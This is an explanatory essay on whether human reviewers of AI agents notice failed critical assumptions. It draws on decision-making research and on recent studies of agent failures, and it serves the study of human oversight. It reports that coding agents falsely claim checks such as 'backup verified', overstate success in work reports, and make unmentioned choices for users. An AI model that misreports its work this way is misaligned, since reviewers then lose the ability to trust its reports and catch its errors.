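# Do human reviewers notice when the assumptions behind an AI decision have failed?

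## What a critical assumption is, and what approving a decision requires

In human review of AI decisions, a person approves, rejects or corrects what an AI system proposes or has done. Companies use it as a safeguard when they hand work to AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough. Much of the case for review depends on the expectation that an informed person will notice when something the decision relies on is false. Evidence on whether people do notice comes from accident records, simulators, trials of machine advice and, since 2025, experiments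 with people who review the work of AI agents.

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in an old database, and an AI agent asks permission to migrate them to a new one. The agent plans to copy the tables, change the format of two columns, switch the website to the new database and delete the old one. The plan is sound only if last night's backup finished, because nobody can reverse the deletion without it. But the disk filled up during the backup, which stopped with only half the tables saved. The engineer on duty reads the plan, finds no mistake in it and approves it.

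A critical assumption is an assumption behind a decision that, if false, would make the decision wrong or harmful. "Last night's backup finished" is one example. The plan may also assume that the migration will be over by noon, but that assumption isn't critical, because if the migration runs until two, somebody waits and the decision was still right. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, borrow a distinction from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language: an assumption is a premise that supports a target, which is the conclusion or action someone wants to reach. A false premise weakens the support for the target, so whether an assumption is critical depends on the target. The same failed backup is harmless to a plan that only reads the tables.

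An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as editing files or using a browser. The engineer in the case is the reviewer, the person who approves, rejects or corrects what the system proposes or has done. The trace is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows its reviewer. In the survey *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 67.0% of the software practitioners who responded said they check an agent's reasoning trace, logs or trajectory.

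### Four ways an assumption fails

In the case as told, the assumption was false from the start. The backup had already failed when the agent wrote its plan, and anyone who opened the log could have seen that. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller, real example. An agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 so that a user could see every serious finding on a search page. The change would work only if the page relied on the default, but the page set its own limit of 100.

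Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give an idea of how common such misreadings are. They analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 11.56% of the episodes, the agent had misread the code, the state of the system or its technical behaviour. An episode could have several labels, so this share overlaps with the shares for other labels. More importantly, their method finds only the failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation, so it cannot show what proportion of failures developers detect.

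Now suppose that the backup did finish. The engineer confirms this and approves the plan at nine. At half past nine, a clean-up job deletes the backup to free disk space, so the assumption becomes false after approval but before the migration starts at ten. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, in which a system verifies a condition, something changes it, and the system acts as if it still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, manually reviewed 66 realistic agent tasks and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. This figure counts possible gaps in the agent's own checks rather than actual accidents. A human approval between the check and the action can only lengthen the gap. The engineer could not have seen the later deletion at nine, however careful the review, so a person or program has to check again at the moment of action.

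An agent may also make a choice on the user's behalf without mentioning it. The user asked the agent to move "the customer records", and the agent left out closed accounts without saying so in its plan. The agent's false assumption is about what the user wants, and a reviewer can't check that in a log. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had acted on a misreading of the request in 26.95% of episodes. In 44.10% of those, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer had left a consequential gap in the instructions and the agent had filled it plausibly but wrongly, for instance with an endlessly scrolling list where the developer wanted numbered pages.

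Agents rarely flag such gaps. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed or blurred details in questions for three research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. Every agent most often went on with no sign of having recognised the gap, rather than asking for the missing detail or stating an assumption. The answers met the original need less well, but in the two agents whose citations the researchers could score, the cited sources supported the text about as well as before. A reviewer who checked only the citations would probably not notice the gap.

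Whether a reviewer sees the assumptions also depends on the model. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's more often leave them out. In its example, someone who uses public transport gets a travel plan that assumes a car without saying so. A stated assumption gives the reviewer something to dispute, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer. In three of four conditions, Wen and colleagues found larger losses of quality in runs that stated an assumption than in runs that showed no awareness of a gap, possibly because agents recognise only the worst gaps.

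Finally, the agent's report may describe the assumption as checked when it was not. For example, the agent runs a command that confirms only that a backup folder exists, then writes "backup verified" in its report. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). That figure includes every kind of misstatement about the agent's own work, even a wrong count of files. Another of their samples is more relevant to misreported checks. Of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 21 misreported the outcome of a check, and 56 treated a genuine but limited step as proof that the whole task had succeeded.

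One of their cases is close to the invented one. A user's server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it should have run. The edit was real, as were the passing tests and successful uploads in many of the other cases. False reports like these are hard to detect because most of what surrounds them is true.

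A false report usually accompanies another failure and removes the reviewer's reason to look for it. The solution is an external check, which tests the result or the state of the world without relying on the agent's account or the reviewer's attention. For example, a script could restore the backup to a spare machine and block the migration if the restore fails.

### From looking at a plan to catching the failure

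A reviewer can be present at a decision without checking it, and can check it without finding out that an assumption has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish perceived oversight (how thorough and confident people feel), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the defect). They study oversight using silent defects, which are errors that trigger no warning and pass the checks supplied. The failed backup is a silent defect if the job wrote its error to a log that nobody opens.

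Their analysis breaks a catch into five steps. For the engineer they would run as follows:

1. She checks at all, beyond whatever the procedure forces on her.
2. She checks the relevant thing, which is the backup and not the column formats.
3. She obtains evidence that could reveal the failure. Last night's date on a backup file is no use, since a half-finished job leaves one too. The job's log or a trial restore would do.
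4. She recognises what the evidence means. If the file is half its usual size, she does not put it down to better compression.
5. She acts: she stops the migration and gets the backup done.

The least obvious step is the one from relevant checking to revealing evidence, as one of the study's programming tasks shows. The agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing billing code with cancelled charges is sensible, but the faulty code passes that test. A charge followed by an equal refund exposes the error, because the balance should be zero and the code still reports the full charge.

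The chance of a catch is the product of the chances of the steps:

P(catch) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance that the reviewer completes that step given that she has completed the ones before it, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. If each p is 0.8, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a reviewer who is good at every step still misses about two failures in three. Making one step perfect raises the product only to 0.41. To catch 80% of failures, she would need about 0.96 at every step.

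The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, and the reviewer can't control some of the factors. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for oversight that are similar to the steps in the chain: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, she has the authority and skill to intervene, and a workable intervention exists. If the approval screen gives no access to the backup log, and she has no other way to see it, p₃ is zero and neither training nor diligence will help. p₅ is also zero if she lacks permission to stop the migration.

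The values of p₁, p₂ and p₃ also depend on the kind of failure. If an assumption becomes false after approval, p₃ is zero when the reviewer looks. An unmentioned choice probably lowers p₂, since nothing on the page points to it, and a false report of a check probably lowers p₁.

The formula is a simplification that leaves out luck, since people occasionally find an error while looking for something else. Dissanayake and colleagues saw some additional check in 65 of 71 tasks with a silent defect, and a successful repair in 28. Two of those repairs did not follow the main sequence.

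### Detection rate and overall accuracy

When failures are rare, how often reviewers are right is a nearly worthless measure of their performance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approval requests rest on a failed assumption. A reviewer who approves all of them is right 98% of the time but catches none of the failures. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection of agent-written code with inspection by independent agents, contends that human review of such code becomes this kind of rubber stamp in practice.

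The relevant measure is the detection rate, the share of cases with a failed assumption or seeded error in which the reviewer finds the problem. It must be read alongside the share of sound requests she wrongly rejects, because any reviewer can raise her detection rate by rejecting more requests.

| Reviewer | Failures caught, of 20 | Sound requests rejected, of 980 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
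| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly rejects 5% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |
| Rejects 40% at random | 8 | 392 | 59.6% |

The reviewer in the middle row catches 8 of the 20 failures, but her accuracy is four points lower than that of the reviewer who approves everything without looking. She misses the other 12 failures, and 49 of her 57 rejections, about six in seven, are mistaken. To match the other reviewer's accuracy while still catching 8 failures, she could make no more than 8 mistaken rejections among the 980 sound requests, a rate of about 0.8%.

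Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure. She catches 8 failures but needlessly delays 49 decisions by rejecting them. Leaving aside the time she spends, review is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than about six times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. Losing a customer database easily meets that threshold, but a misplaced button on a web page may not.

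### Disagreement about what counts as an assumption

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which requests rest on a failed assumption. Experimenters know because they plant the errors. In ordinary work, a person first has to notice that the plan contains an assumption, and people differ widely on what counts as an assumption.

Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or manage machine-learning systems. Some saw assumptions as givens outside the work that make it possible, such as the idea that numbers can model human behaviour. One developer said that if this idea were false, there would be no work to do. Others saw assumptions as part of the work, in choices about data, models or business goals. People rarely examined the givens, and they mostly examined the choices late, when a result surprised someone. For example, one technical lead described looking for faults in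 the data only after a model had performed suspiciously well.

Written records were of limited help. Another technical lead condensed assumptions into short statements and later forgot the thinking behind them. A lead data scientist treated the safety documents that accompany language models like "terms and conditions".

Mothilal and colleagues also show that a one-word answer can contain several assumptions. The developers of PaLM 2, a Google language model, answered "No" when asked whether they prioritised particular groups among the people who label data. The researchers draw three assumptions from that answer: that groups are equally represented to begin with, that doing nothing is better than adjusting the balance, and that hiring stays inclusive if no group gets priority.

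The researchers interviewed a small sample of people, chosen for relevant experience, about building models rather than approving an agent's actions. Still, the same difficulty should affect the engineer and her colleagues. Two of them could each check every assumption they see in the migration plan, but notice different assumptions and both miss the one about the backup.

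## How experts are thought to notice that they are wrong

People expect experience to help reviewers notice false assumptions. Most of the theory about how it might help comes from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty. The field dates from a 1989 meeting of about 30 researchers. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collected its early models.

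The psychologist Gary Klein describes one of the field's best-known cases. A fire lieutenant led a hose crew into a one-storey house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water twice, but each time it roared back, and they retreated a few steps to regroup. The lieutenant could not point to any danger, but he felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement underneath. His decision to fight the fire from inside had depended on the assumption that it was in the kitchen.

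He got his crew out without working out which assumption had failed. In terms of the five steps of a catch, he acted before he had recognised what the evidence meant. Four theories explain the time between the second attempt with the hose and the order to leave differently, and they imply different things about when an expert would have stayed inside.

### Recognition and surprise

Klein's own explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, which grew out of a study of fire commanders, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers had expected the commanders to compare a couple of options before choosing, but the commanders usually thought of only one. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) uses 156 decision points from more than 30 incidents to explain how one option could be enough. The commanders made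 over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute.

A commander first recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind. He then knows which cues to watch, what goal is reasonable, what action is typical and what to expect next. If he doubts the action, he imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If he finds a flaw, he repairs the plan or moves on to the next most typical action. He can also use his expectations to discover that he has misjudged the situation. When something does not fit the pattern, he asks whether this is really the kind of situation he took it for, and he may try to build a story that explains all the cues.

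The lieutenant had taken the blaze for a small kitchen fire, which dies down when a crew sprays water on it. In Klein's reconstruction, the room was also too hot and too quiet for such a fire, because the heat was coming up through a floor that muffled the noise. Klein (2011) argues in *Insight* that people cannot trace where such judgements come from, because the judgements rest on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Commanders also look for mismatches deliberately. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes a commander who sends a hose crew through the front door and watches for a change in the smoke's colour that would show the water was working.

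If this model is right, an expert notices a false assumption when it makes something visible happen differently from what she expected. A novice with no expectations would see the same event and not be surprised. But the expert should also miss a false assumption that has no visible effect. Imagining how the plan will unfold doesn't solve this problem, because people imagine with what they already believe. If the engineer believes last night's backup exists, she will include it when she imagines the database migration, and the plan will seem to work even if the backup is missing.

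The best experimental support for the model concerns how quickly experts think of good options. Klein and his co-workers gave four difficult chess positions to each of 16 skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves playable, but 41 of the 64 first moves were among them. This shows that experience brings good options to mind quickly, but not that experts notice when they have misread a situation, and a chess player can see the whole board. The evidence from fires is closer to the question, but it consists of commanders' own accounts, which Klein warns may be distorted by poor memory. The lieutenant's story is also a survivor's account of a success, so it can show that experts sometimes notice such errors, but not how often.

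### Questioning a frame or explaining the surprise away

A surprised person can still keep the wrong explanation, and the data/frame theory of sensemaking describes how. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) start from the idea that people always approach events from some viewpoint, however minimal. This viewpoint, called a frame, is a person's working explanation of a situation and guides what they look for and expect. In *FOCUS*, a study for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) describe facts and frames as influencing each other. One or two early facts serve as anchors that suggest a frame, and the frame then affects which later facts the person notices and how they interpret them.

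Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things people do with frames: elaborate a frame by adding detail, question it, preserve it, compare it with a rival, replace it, or search for one when they have none. A person preserves a frame by playing down a fact that contradicts it or by finding a special reason for that fact. The lieutenant could have blamed the first failed attempt on low hose pressure, or on burning grease that kept the fire going, and either explanation would have kept the crew inside. If he had continued like this, he would have shown fixation, which means keeping an assessment after evidence against it has become available. Fixation also occurs in real accidents.

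The same researchers tested how often people question a frame, using a real episode from Kosovo. American forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college, with one armoured vehicle in front and one behind. To save money, they withdrew the vehicles in stages and put a lightly armed guard on the bus. Ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 10. The planners had assumed that the students decided whether to ride, but their mothers made that decision.

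Sixty people read the story without its ending and thought aloud about it. Twenty were lay people, and 23 had nearly finished training in information operations, the army branch that had handled the episode. The other 17 had worked in that branch in the field, and colleagues had named four of them as experts. Most participants (73%) identified the drop in riders as the central problem, and experience made no difference. Far fewer asked the questions that could have exposed the false assumption.

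| Group | Asked why the students had stopped riding | Questioned whether the students were deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people (20) | 10% | 5% |
| Trainees (23) | 4% | 9% |
| Field experience (13) | 23% | 23% |
| Named experts (4) | 50% | 50% |

In the last two groups combined, 5 of the 17 people with field experience questioned the assumption, compared with 3 of the 43 without it. Experience helped a good deal, but 12 of the 17 still did not question the assumption. The 50% for experts amounts to two people, too few to show how experts in general would do. Only three participants in the study suggested that families might be deciding, and field experience made no difference to that. In the real episode, the Americans had a cultural adviser who was a Serb by birth, and she missed it too.

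Noticing something odd is therefore different from questioning the assumption behind it, and experience seems to help mainly with the second. A person's goal may matter too. Sieck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who gave people a false hypothesis about how genes control one another and let them run simulated tests. Those who kept looking for support never found the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the inconsistent results tended to find it. A reviewer trying to clear a queue of approvals is probably closer to the first group.

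People may also question reassuring evidence less than alarming evidence. In another of the army study's scenarios, an Afghan governor had met with American adversaries, although much of his record suggested that he was friendly. Of the participants with field experience, 77% questioned the evidence against him, compared with 45% of lay people. Participants questioned the evidence in his favour only 25% of the time, whatever their experience. One scenario can't establish a general rule, and suspicion of the governor was misplaced. But "backup verified" is also reassuring evidence, and a reviewer who treats it as these participants treated the governor's good record will usually not question it.

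### Looking for assumptions on purpose

In *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996) describe a recognition/metacognition model in which searching for assumptions is a distinct skill. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. On this model, an expert recognises a situation much as Klein describes and then, if there is time, checks the result for weaknesses. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) developed the model from interviews with naval officers who had to decide whether to fire on aircraft or vessels whose intentions were unclear.

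In this model, the expert first separates what she has observed from what she has inferred, then looks for three kinds of weakness in the argument that connects them. The evidence may be incomplete and have no bearing on the conclusion, or some of it may conflict with the rest. It may also be unreliable, meaning that it supports the conclusion only if some unexamined assumption is true. For example, a plane that turns towards a ship looks hostile until the officer realises that it is too far away to have detected the ship. The expert responds by collecting more information, searching her memory or changing an assumption to see what follows.

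One of the interviews, for example, was about an aircraft that appeared on radar close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, flew towards it, ignored radio warnings and then began to circle. The officer on watch suspected an attack, but an attacker had no reason to circle, so he could keep that explanation only by assuming that the plane's radar had broken. His captain thought it was a friendly plane with a broken radio, trying to fly the triangle that identified returning aircraft. The plane's path did not look much like a triangle, so the captain had to assume that the pilot was flying it very badly. The captain was right, but he had kept the ship's weapons ready in case he was wrong.

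Both men explained away evidence that did not fit, which is not always a mistake, since one of them reached the truth that way. Cohen and colleagues compare each such explanation to stretching a spring, which resists more each time and finally snaps back. An expert keeps track of how many doubtful assumptions an explanation needs and tries another when there are too many. To keep believing he was facing a kitchen fire, the lieutenant needed one excuse for the first failed attempt, another for the second, and more for the heat and the quiet. He had no better explanation, but he could still act on the possibility that his first one was wrong.

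Experts do not test their assumptions for every decision. Cohen and colleagues propose a "quick test" for whether to think further: the delay must be acceptable, a mistake must have serious consequences, and something about the situation must be unusual or doubtful. The engineer's migration meets the first two conditions, since it can wait an hour and the data are valuable, but nothing about the request looks unusual. An engineer who is very good at testing assumptions might therefore not test them here, and so miss a silent defect.

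Cohen and colleagues built a technique for such cases into training for naval officers. A person imagines that an infallible crystal ball has told her that her conclusion is wrong even though her observations are correct, and she has to explain how that could be. Each explanation exposes an assumption. If the engineer imagines that the migration has destroyed the customer records even though the agent carried out every step as planned, she will probably think of the backup quite soon.

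Researchers disagree about how far such habits can replace knowledge of the field. After their first year of research, Sieck and colleagues concluded that novices would gain little from lessons in thinking like experts, because novices already tried to make the same kinds of connections and mainly lacked the knowledge to make good ones. In the later bus experiment, however, experienced participants did ask better questions, which complicated that view. Cohen and colleagues accept that their strategies work only when combined with knowledge of a particular field. The remaining disagreement is about how much reviewers with moderate knowledge gain from learning to question it. On either view, a reviewer who has never heard of a backup that stops halfway is unlikely to think of one.

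### Seeing the facts and misunderstanding them

Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness separates failures to see from failures to understand. It divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The lieutenant perceived that the water was having no effect and understood only that this was not the fire he had expected. His projection was little more than a feeling that the house was unsafe, but it was enough.

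The levels are connected by a mental model, which is a person's knowledge of how a kind of system works. If the model is wrong, a person can perceive something accurately and still misunderstand it. For example, the engineer correctly reads last night's date on the half-finished backup file, but she concludes that the data are safe because in her mental model a dated file means a finished backup. Checking the date again would not reveal her mistake.

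The engineer's mental model also affects where she looks. Fire Engineering's *Decision Theory for the Fire Service* describes how people automatically use experience and expectation to sort important information from unimportant. The engineer might have seen that the file was half its usual size, but her model gave her no reason to check.

A longer trace or a better display should therefore help a reviewer who lacks a fact much more than one who has the fact but misreads it. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) likewise argues that experienced people mostly need help making sense of events and seldom need help choosing between options.

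### When experience deserves trust

None of these theories covers how to decide which experts to believe. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, worked on that question with Klein for several years. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition.

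The first condition is a regular environment, in which cues that a person could in principle identify have stable relationships with what happens next. The second is a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests showed them. People who pick individual stocks don't meet the first, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding don't meet the second, because they have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

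People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment in which people learn false lessons from feedback "wicked".

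The two conditions apply to individual tasks, so a person can meet them for some parts of her job and not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. A senior engineer may have excellent intuitions about database design but unreliable ones about whether an agent really checked a backup.

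She can't rely on her confidence to tell a sound intuition from an unsound one. According to Kahneman and Klein, the two feel the same, and confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. They credit experts with being able to notice when something in the outside world breaks a familiar pattern, as the lieutenant did. But even experts seem to have little ability to tell by introspection that one of their own judgements has no good basis.

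Kahneman and Klein also partly agreed about machines. They held that algorithms do better than people where cues are weak and consistency matters, and also in highly predictable settings, where people fail through occasional lapses of attention. They thought people should still supervise algorithms that replace human judgement, in case conditions change. But they warned that this is hard to sustain, because operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions. They linked this to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves.

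Kahneman and Klein still differed, partly in temperament. Kahneman mostly saw resistance to formal decision methods as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the methods. In 2015 Klein still complained that researchers who study biases rely mainly on inexperienced participants and try to debunk experts more than to understand them, although he also stressed that experience does not automatically become expertise.

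Klein had mostly studied people such as firefighters, who often recognise that a case is unfamiliar, while Kahneman was more interested in professionals who stay just as confident when they move from tasks they have mastered to tasks they have not. If reviewers resemble Klein's experts, an engineer checking a plan beyond her expertise will usually know it and ask for help, but if they resemble Kahneman's, she will approve the plan and feel sure about it. The two men had different hunches about how often intuition fails, and their article gives no rate that could settle the matter. Their conditions for reliable intuition suggest that which group reviewers resemble depends on the feedback they get.

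### When the frame comes from a machine

The lieutenant formed his own explanation of the fire and then tested it with water. An engineer who approves a migration in advance has no such result to observe. She reads a plan and a trace that the agent produced while relying on the false assumption. Much of their content will fit that assumption, because it shaped what the agent looked for and reported. Any surprise has to come from something she knows independently or looks up herself.

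A reviewer who comes to the problem fresh could have an advantage, because she has not spent an hour building the plan and has less reason to defend it. Sieck and colleagues argue that software cannot pass understanding directly to an analyst, who always interprets its output through frames of her own. The captain in the Gulf of Sidra, like a reviewer, received a finished explanation, and he rejected it. But he could consider the aircraft's movements as well as his officer's opinion of them. A reviewer who sees only the trace takes her first facts from the agent, and if early facts anchor a frame, her frame will probably resemble the agent's.

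Cohen and colleagues' method begins by separating observations from inferences, and the trace can also make this harder. For example, "Backup verified" is a conclusion drawn from an observation such as "The backup folder contains a file dated last night." A reviewer who reads the conclusion as an observation accepts the assumption behind it before examining it.

Whether the reviewer can learn to do better depends on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Software probably meets the first in many cases. A failed backup, for example, usually leaves signs such as an error in the log or a file that is too small. The wording of the trace is a much less dependable cue, since a false report can look like a true one. Song and colleagues found that models differ in whether they state their assumptions, so a reviewer who has learned to read one model's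 reports may misread those of its replacement.

Rarity also matters. Kahneman and Klein describe approving personal loans as a task with weak cues, partly because so few borrowers default, and they would give it to an algorithm. Failed assumptions may be just as rare among approval requests. But the engineer can check a log to see whether the backup finished, while a loan officer can't look up whether a borrower will default. The engineer's environment is fairly regular, though much less so if she can't look beyond the trace.

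The feedback condition is harder to meet. If the engineer rejects a plan and nobody runs it, she may never learn whether it would have worked. If she approves a plan that rests on a false assumption, the plan may still do no harm. Suppose the agent copies every table correctly and then deletes the old database. The backup is missing, but nobody needs it, so the engineer concludes that approving the plan was fine. Her environment is then wicked in Hogarth's sense. If the new database proves faulty a month later, somebody still has to connect the loss with her approval before she can learn from it.

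The reviewer from the earlier table, who catches 8 failures in 20, might hear of very few of her mistakes. She rejects 57 of the 1,000 requests and approves the other 943, including the 12 failures she missed. If one missed failure in four causes trouble that somebody traces back to her, she hears of roughly three mistakes, and the other 940 approvals all seem to have been correct. She would have to review several thousand requests to learn of a dozen misses, and those might have little in common.

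Reviewers get quick, clear feedback from code that crashes as soon as someone runs it, so they have a good chance of becoming skilled at spotting that kind of fault. Experience of reviewing agents could therefore make a reviewer much better at finding visible errors but hardly any better at finding silent defects, while her confidence grows for both.

### What the theories predict

Researchers can test these ideas by planting failed assumptions in agents' plans, then measuring how often reviewers notice them and how often reviewers reject sound plans.

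1. Experience should raise the detection rate most when a failed assumption produces a visible oddity. Experimenters could plant the same failed backup twice, once with a surprising file size in the trace and once with no visible sign. If experts beat novices by as much in the second case, surprise is not the main source of their advantage.

2. More reviewers should mention the oddity than question the assumption behind it, as in the bus experiment. Experimenters would need to score the two separately, because a reviewer who writes "the file looks small" and then approves the plan has noticed something without catching the failure.

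3. Reviewers who write down what must be true for the task to be safe before they see the agent's plan should catch more failures than those who read the plan first. If the order makes no difference, taking over a finished frame matters less than the data/frame theory implies.

4. When a request looks routine, extra time and higher stakes should help only a little, because the third part of the quick test still fails. An instruction to assume that the plan has gone wrong and explain why should help more.

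5. A more coherent trace should make reviewers more confident even when its central claim is false. Experimenters could hold the facts constant and vary only how smoothly the agent's account connects them.

6. Practice should improve the detection of silent defects only if reviewers soon learn which of their approvals rested on one. Without that feedback, they should grow more confident without catching more. If they improve anyway, Kahneman and Klein's second condition is too strict for this kind of work.

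## Field interviews and accident records

Much of what researchers know about experts at work comes from asking the experts about hard cases. The standard tool for this is the critical decision method, an interview based on a technique that the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. An expert picks a challenging incident and outlines it. The interviewer then goes back over the incident to build a timeline, marks the points where the expert made a judgement or a decision, and asks what information the expert had at each point. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have done in the expert's place.

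*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) used interviews to study how people first become concerned that events are taking a bad turn. The interviewers asked what people remembered noticing, not why they decided as they did. Because memory is unreliable, the researchers treated the accounts as a source of hypotheses rather than as accurate records. The accounts can still suggest what kinds of cues reveal a false assumption, and who notices them.

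### What first alerts people

The researchers searched more than 1,000 incidents that earlier projects had collected from nurses, weather forecasters, fire commanders, naval officers and others. They added eight new interviews, five about wildland fires and three with surgeons who remove gallbladders. They didn't code the incidents or count types of response, so the 1,000 incidents are not a measured sample. For a first version of the work, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) had selected 52 incidents that involved detecting a problem.

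In one of the clearest cases, an experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was supervising a trainee when she walked past a baby whose skin was mottled and an odd colour. The chart showed an unstable temperature, a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding, and the trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at once because the baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The trainee had noticed the temperature falling over four readings but assumed the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator.

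According to a 1986 model by the management scholar D. A. Cowan, people notice a problem when the differences between what they see and what they want accumulate to a threshold. Klein and colleagues reject this for the cases they studied. The trainee saw four falling temperatures, but they didn't accumulate into a problem because she took them to mean only that the baby needed more warmth. The nurse was worried from her first glance, and she could make sense of the later signs because she knew what sepsis looks like. The researchers conclude that people often notice a discrepancy and reinterpret the situation in a single act. Someone who can't think of another explanation may therefore miss the evidence for it.

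They also doubt that small discrepancies make people steadily more suspicious. A person who was not alarmed by the early ones has probably found an excuse for each, and every excuse should commit her further to her first explanation, until she suddenly abandons it. If so, a decisive piece of evidence will have less effect after several minor oddities than on its own. The researchers offer this as a prediction for others to test.

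Counting discrepancies can't easily explain why the nurse and the trainee differed, but the general claim against the accumulation model is weaker. The researchers chose mostly incidents with subtle cues, because those are the hardest to detect, so their collection can't show how often people notice a problem only after discrepancies accumulate. They also write that none of their cases fitted the accumulation model, yet they describe some in which several anomalies together alerted someone, and they accept that this is consistent with Cowan's account.

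Sometimes the cue is that an expected event doesn't happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser heard that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile roughly toward his ship. He prepared his crew, then noticed that no other ship in the area was reporting a missile, though all of them should have detected it. He decided that the report was probably wrong, stayed ready to defend the ship and turned most of his attention to other matters. There was no missile. A missing line in a backup log is the same sort of cue, since only a reviewer who knows the line should be there will notice its absence.

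The nurses' alertness mattered as well as their knowledge. In half of the intensive-care cases, they were already watching for trouble when they noticed the early signs. Klein and colleagues suspect that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to notice the first signs of a problem than people who have to assess it themselves.

### Guarding against a wrong first diagnosis

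More recent interviews show experts in emergency departments taking deliberate precautions. ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* summarises a study of 43 practitioners who described difficult diagnoses from their careers. In 63.3% of the cases, they connected the symptoms through a story about the illness's cause and where it was heading. They listed the possible diagnoses and ruled them in or out in only 30% of cases. They often had a working diagnosis within moments of seeing the patient.

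A quick story can be wrong in the way the trainee's was. If a relative says the patient's trouble is always a urinary infection, for instance, staff may miss a heart problem. Experienced practitioners worried about this because of their own past mistakes. They often wanted to see the data before hearing anyone's opinion, and one never wanted a colleague to say that a heart tracing was normal. An engineer takes the same precaution when she opens the backup log before reading the agent's summary. Some practitioners also rechecked their assumptions when they felt doubt or unease, much as the fire lieutenant acted on his. The team set out to study successful diagnoses, so the interviews show that experts use these safeguards but not how many errors they prevent.

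### Fixation

Experts can also fall into fixation, keeping to an assessment despite the evidence against it. In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, one of Klein's co-authors on problem detection, described how this happens in real and simulated emergencies in places such as nuclear power plants and steel mills. The first assessment is usually reasonable, given what people know at the time. De Keyser and Woods distinguished three patterns in what follows:

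- "Everything but that": people jump from one explanation to another but never consider the right one.
- "This and nothing else": people repeat the same action or recheck the same reading, even when they can see that it isn't working.
- "Everything is OK": people don't react, because they explain away each sign of trouble.

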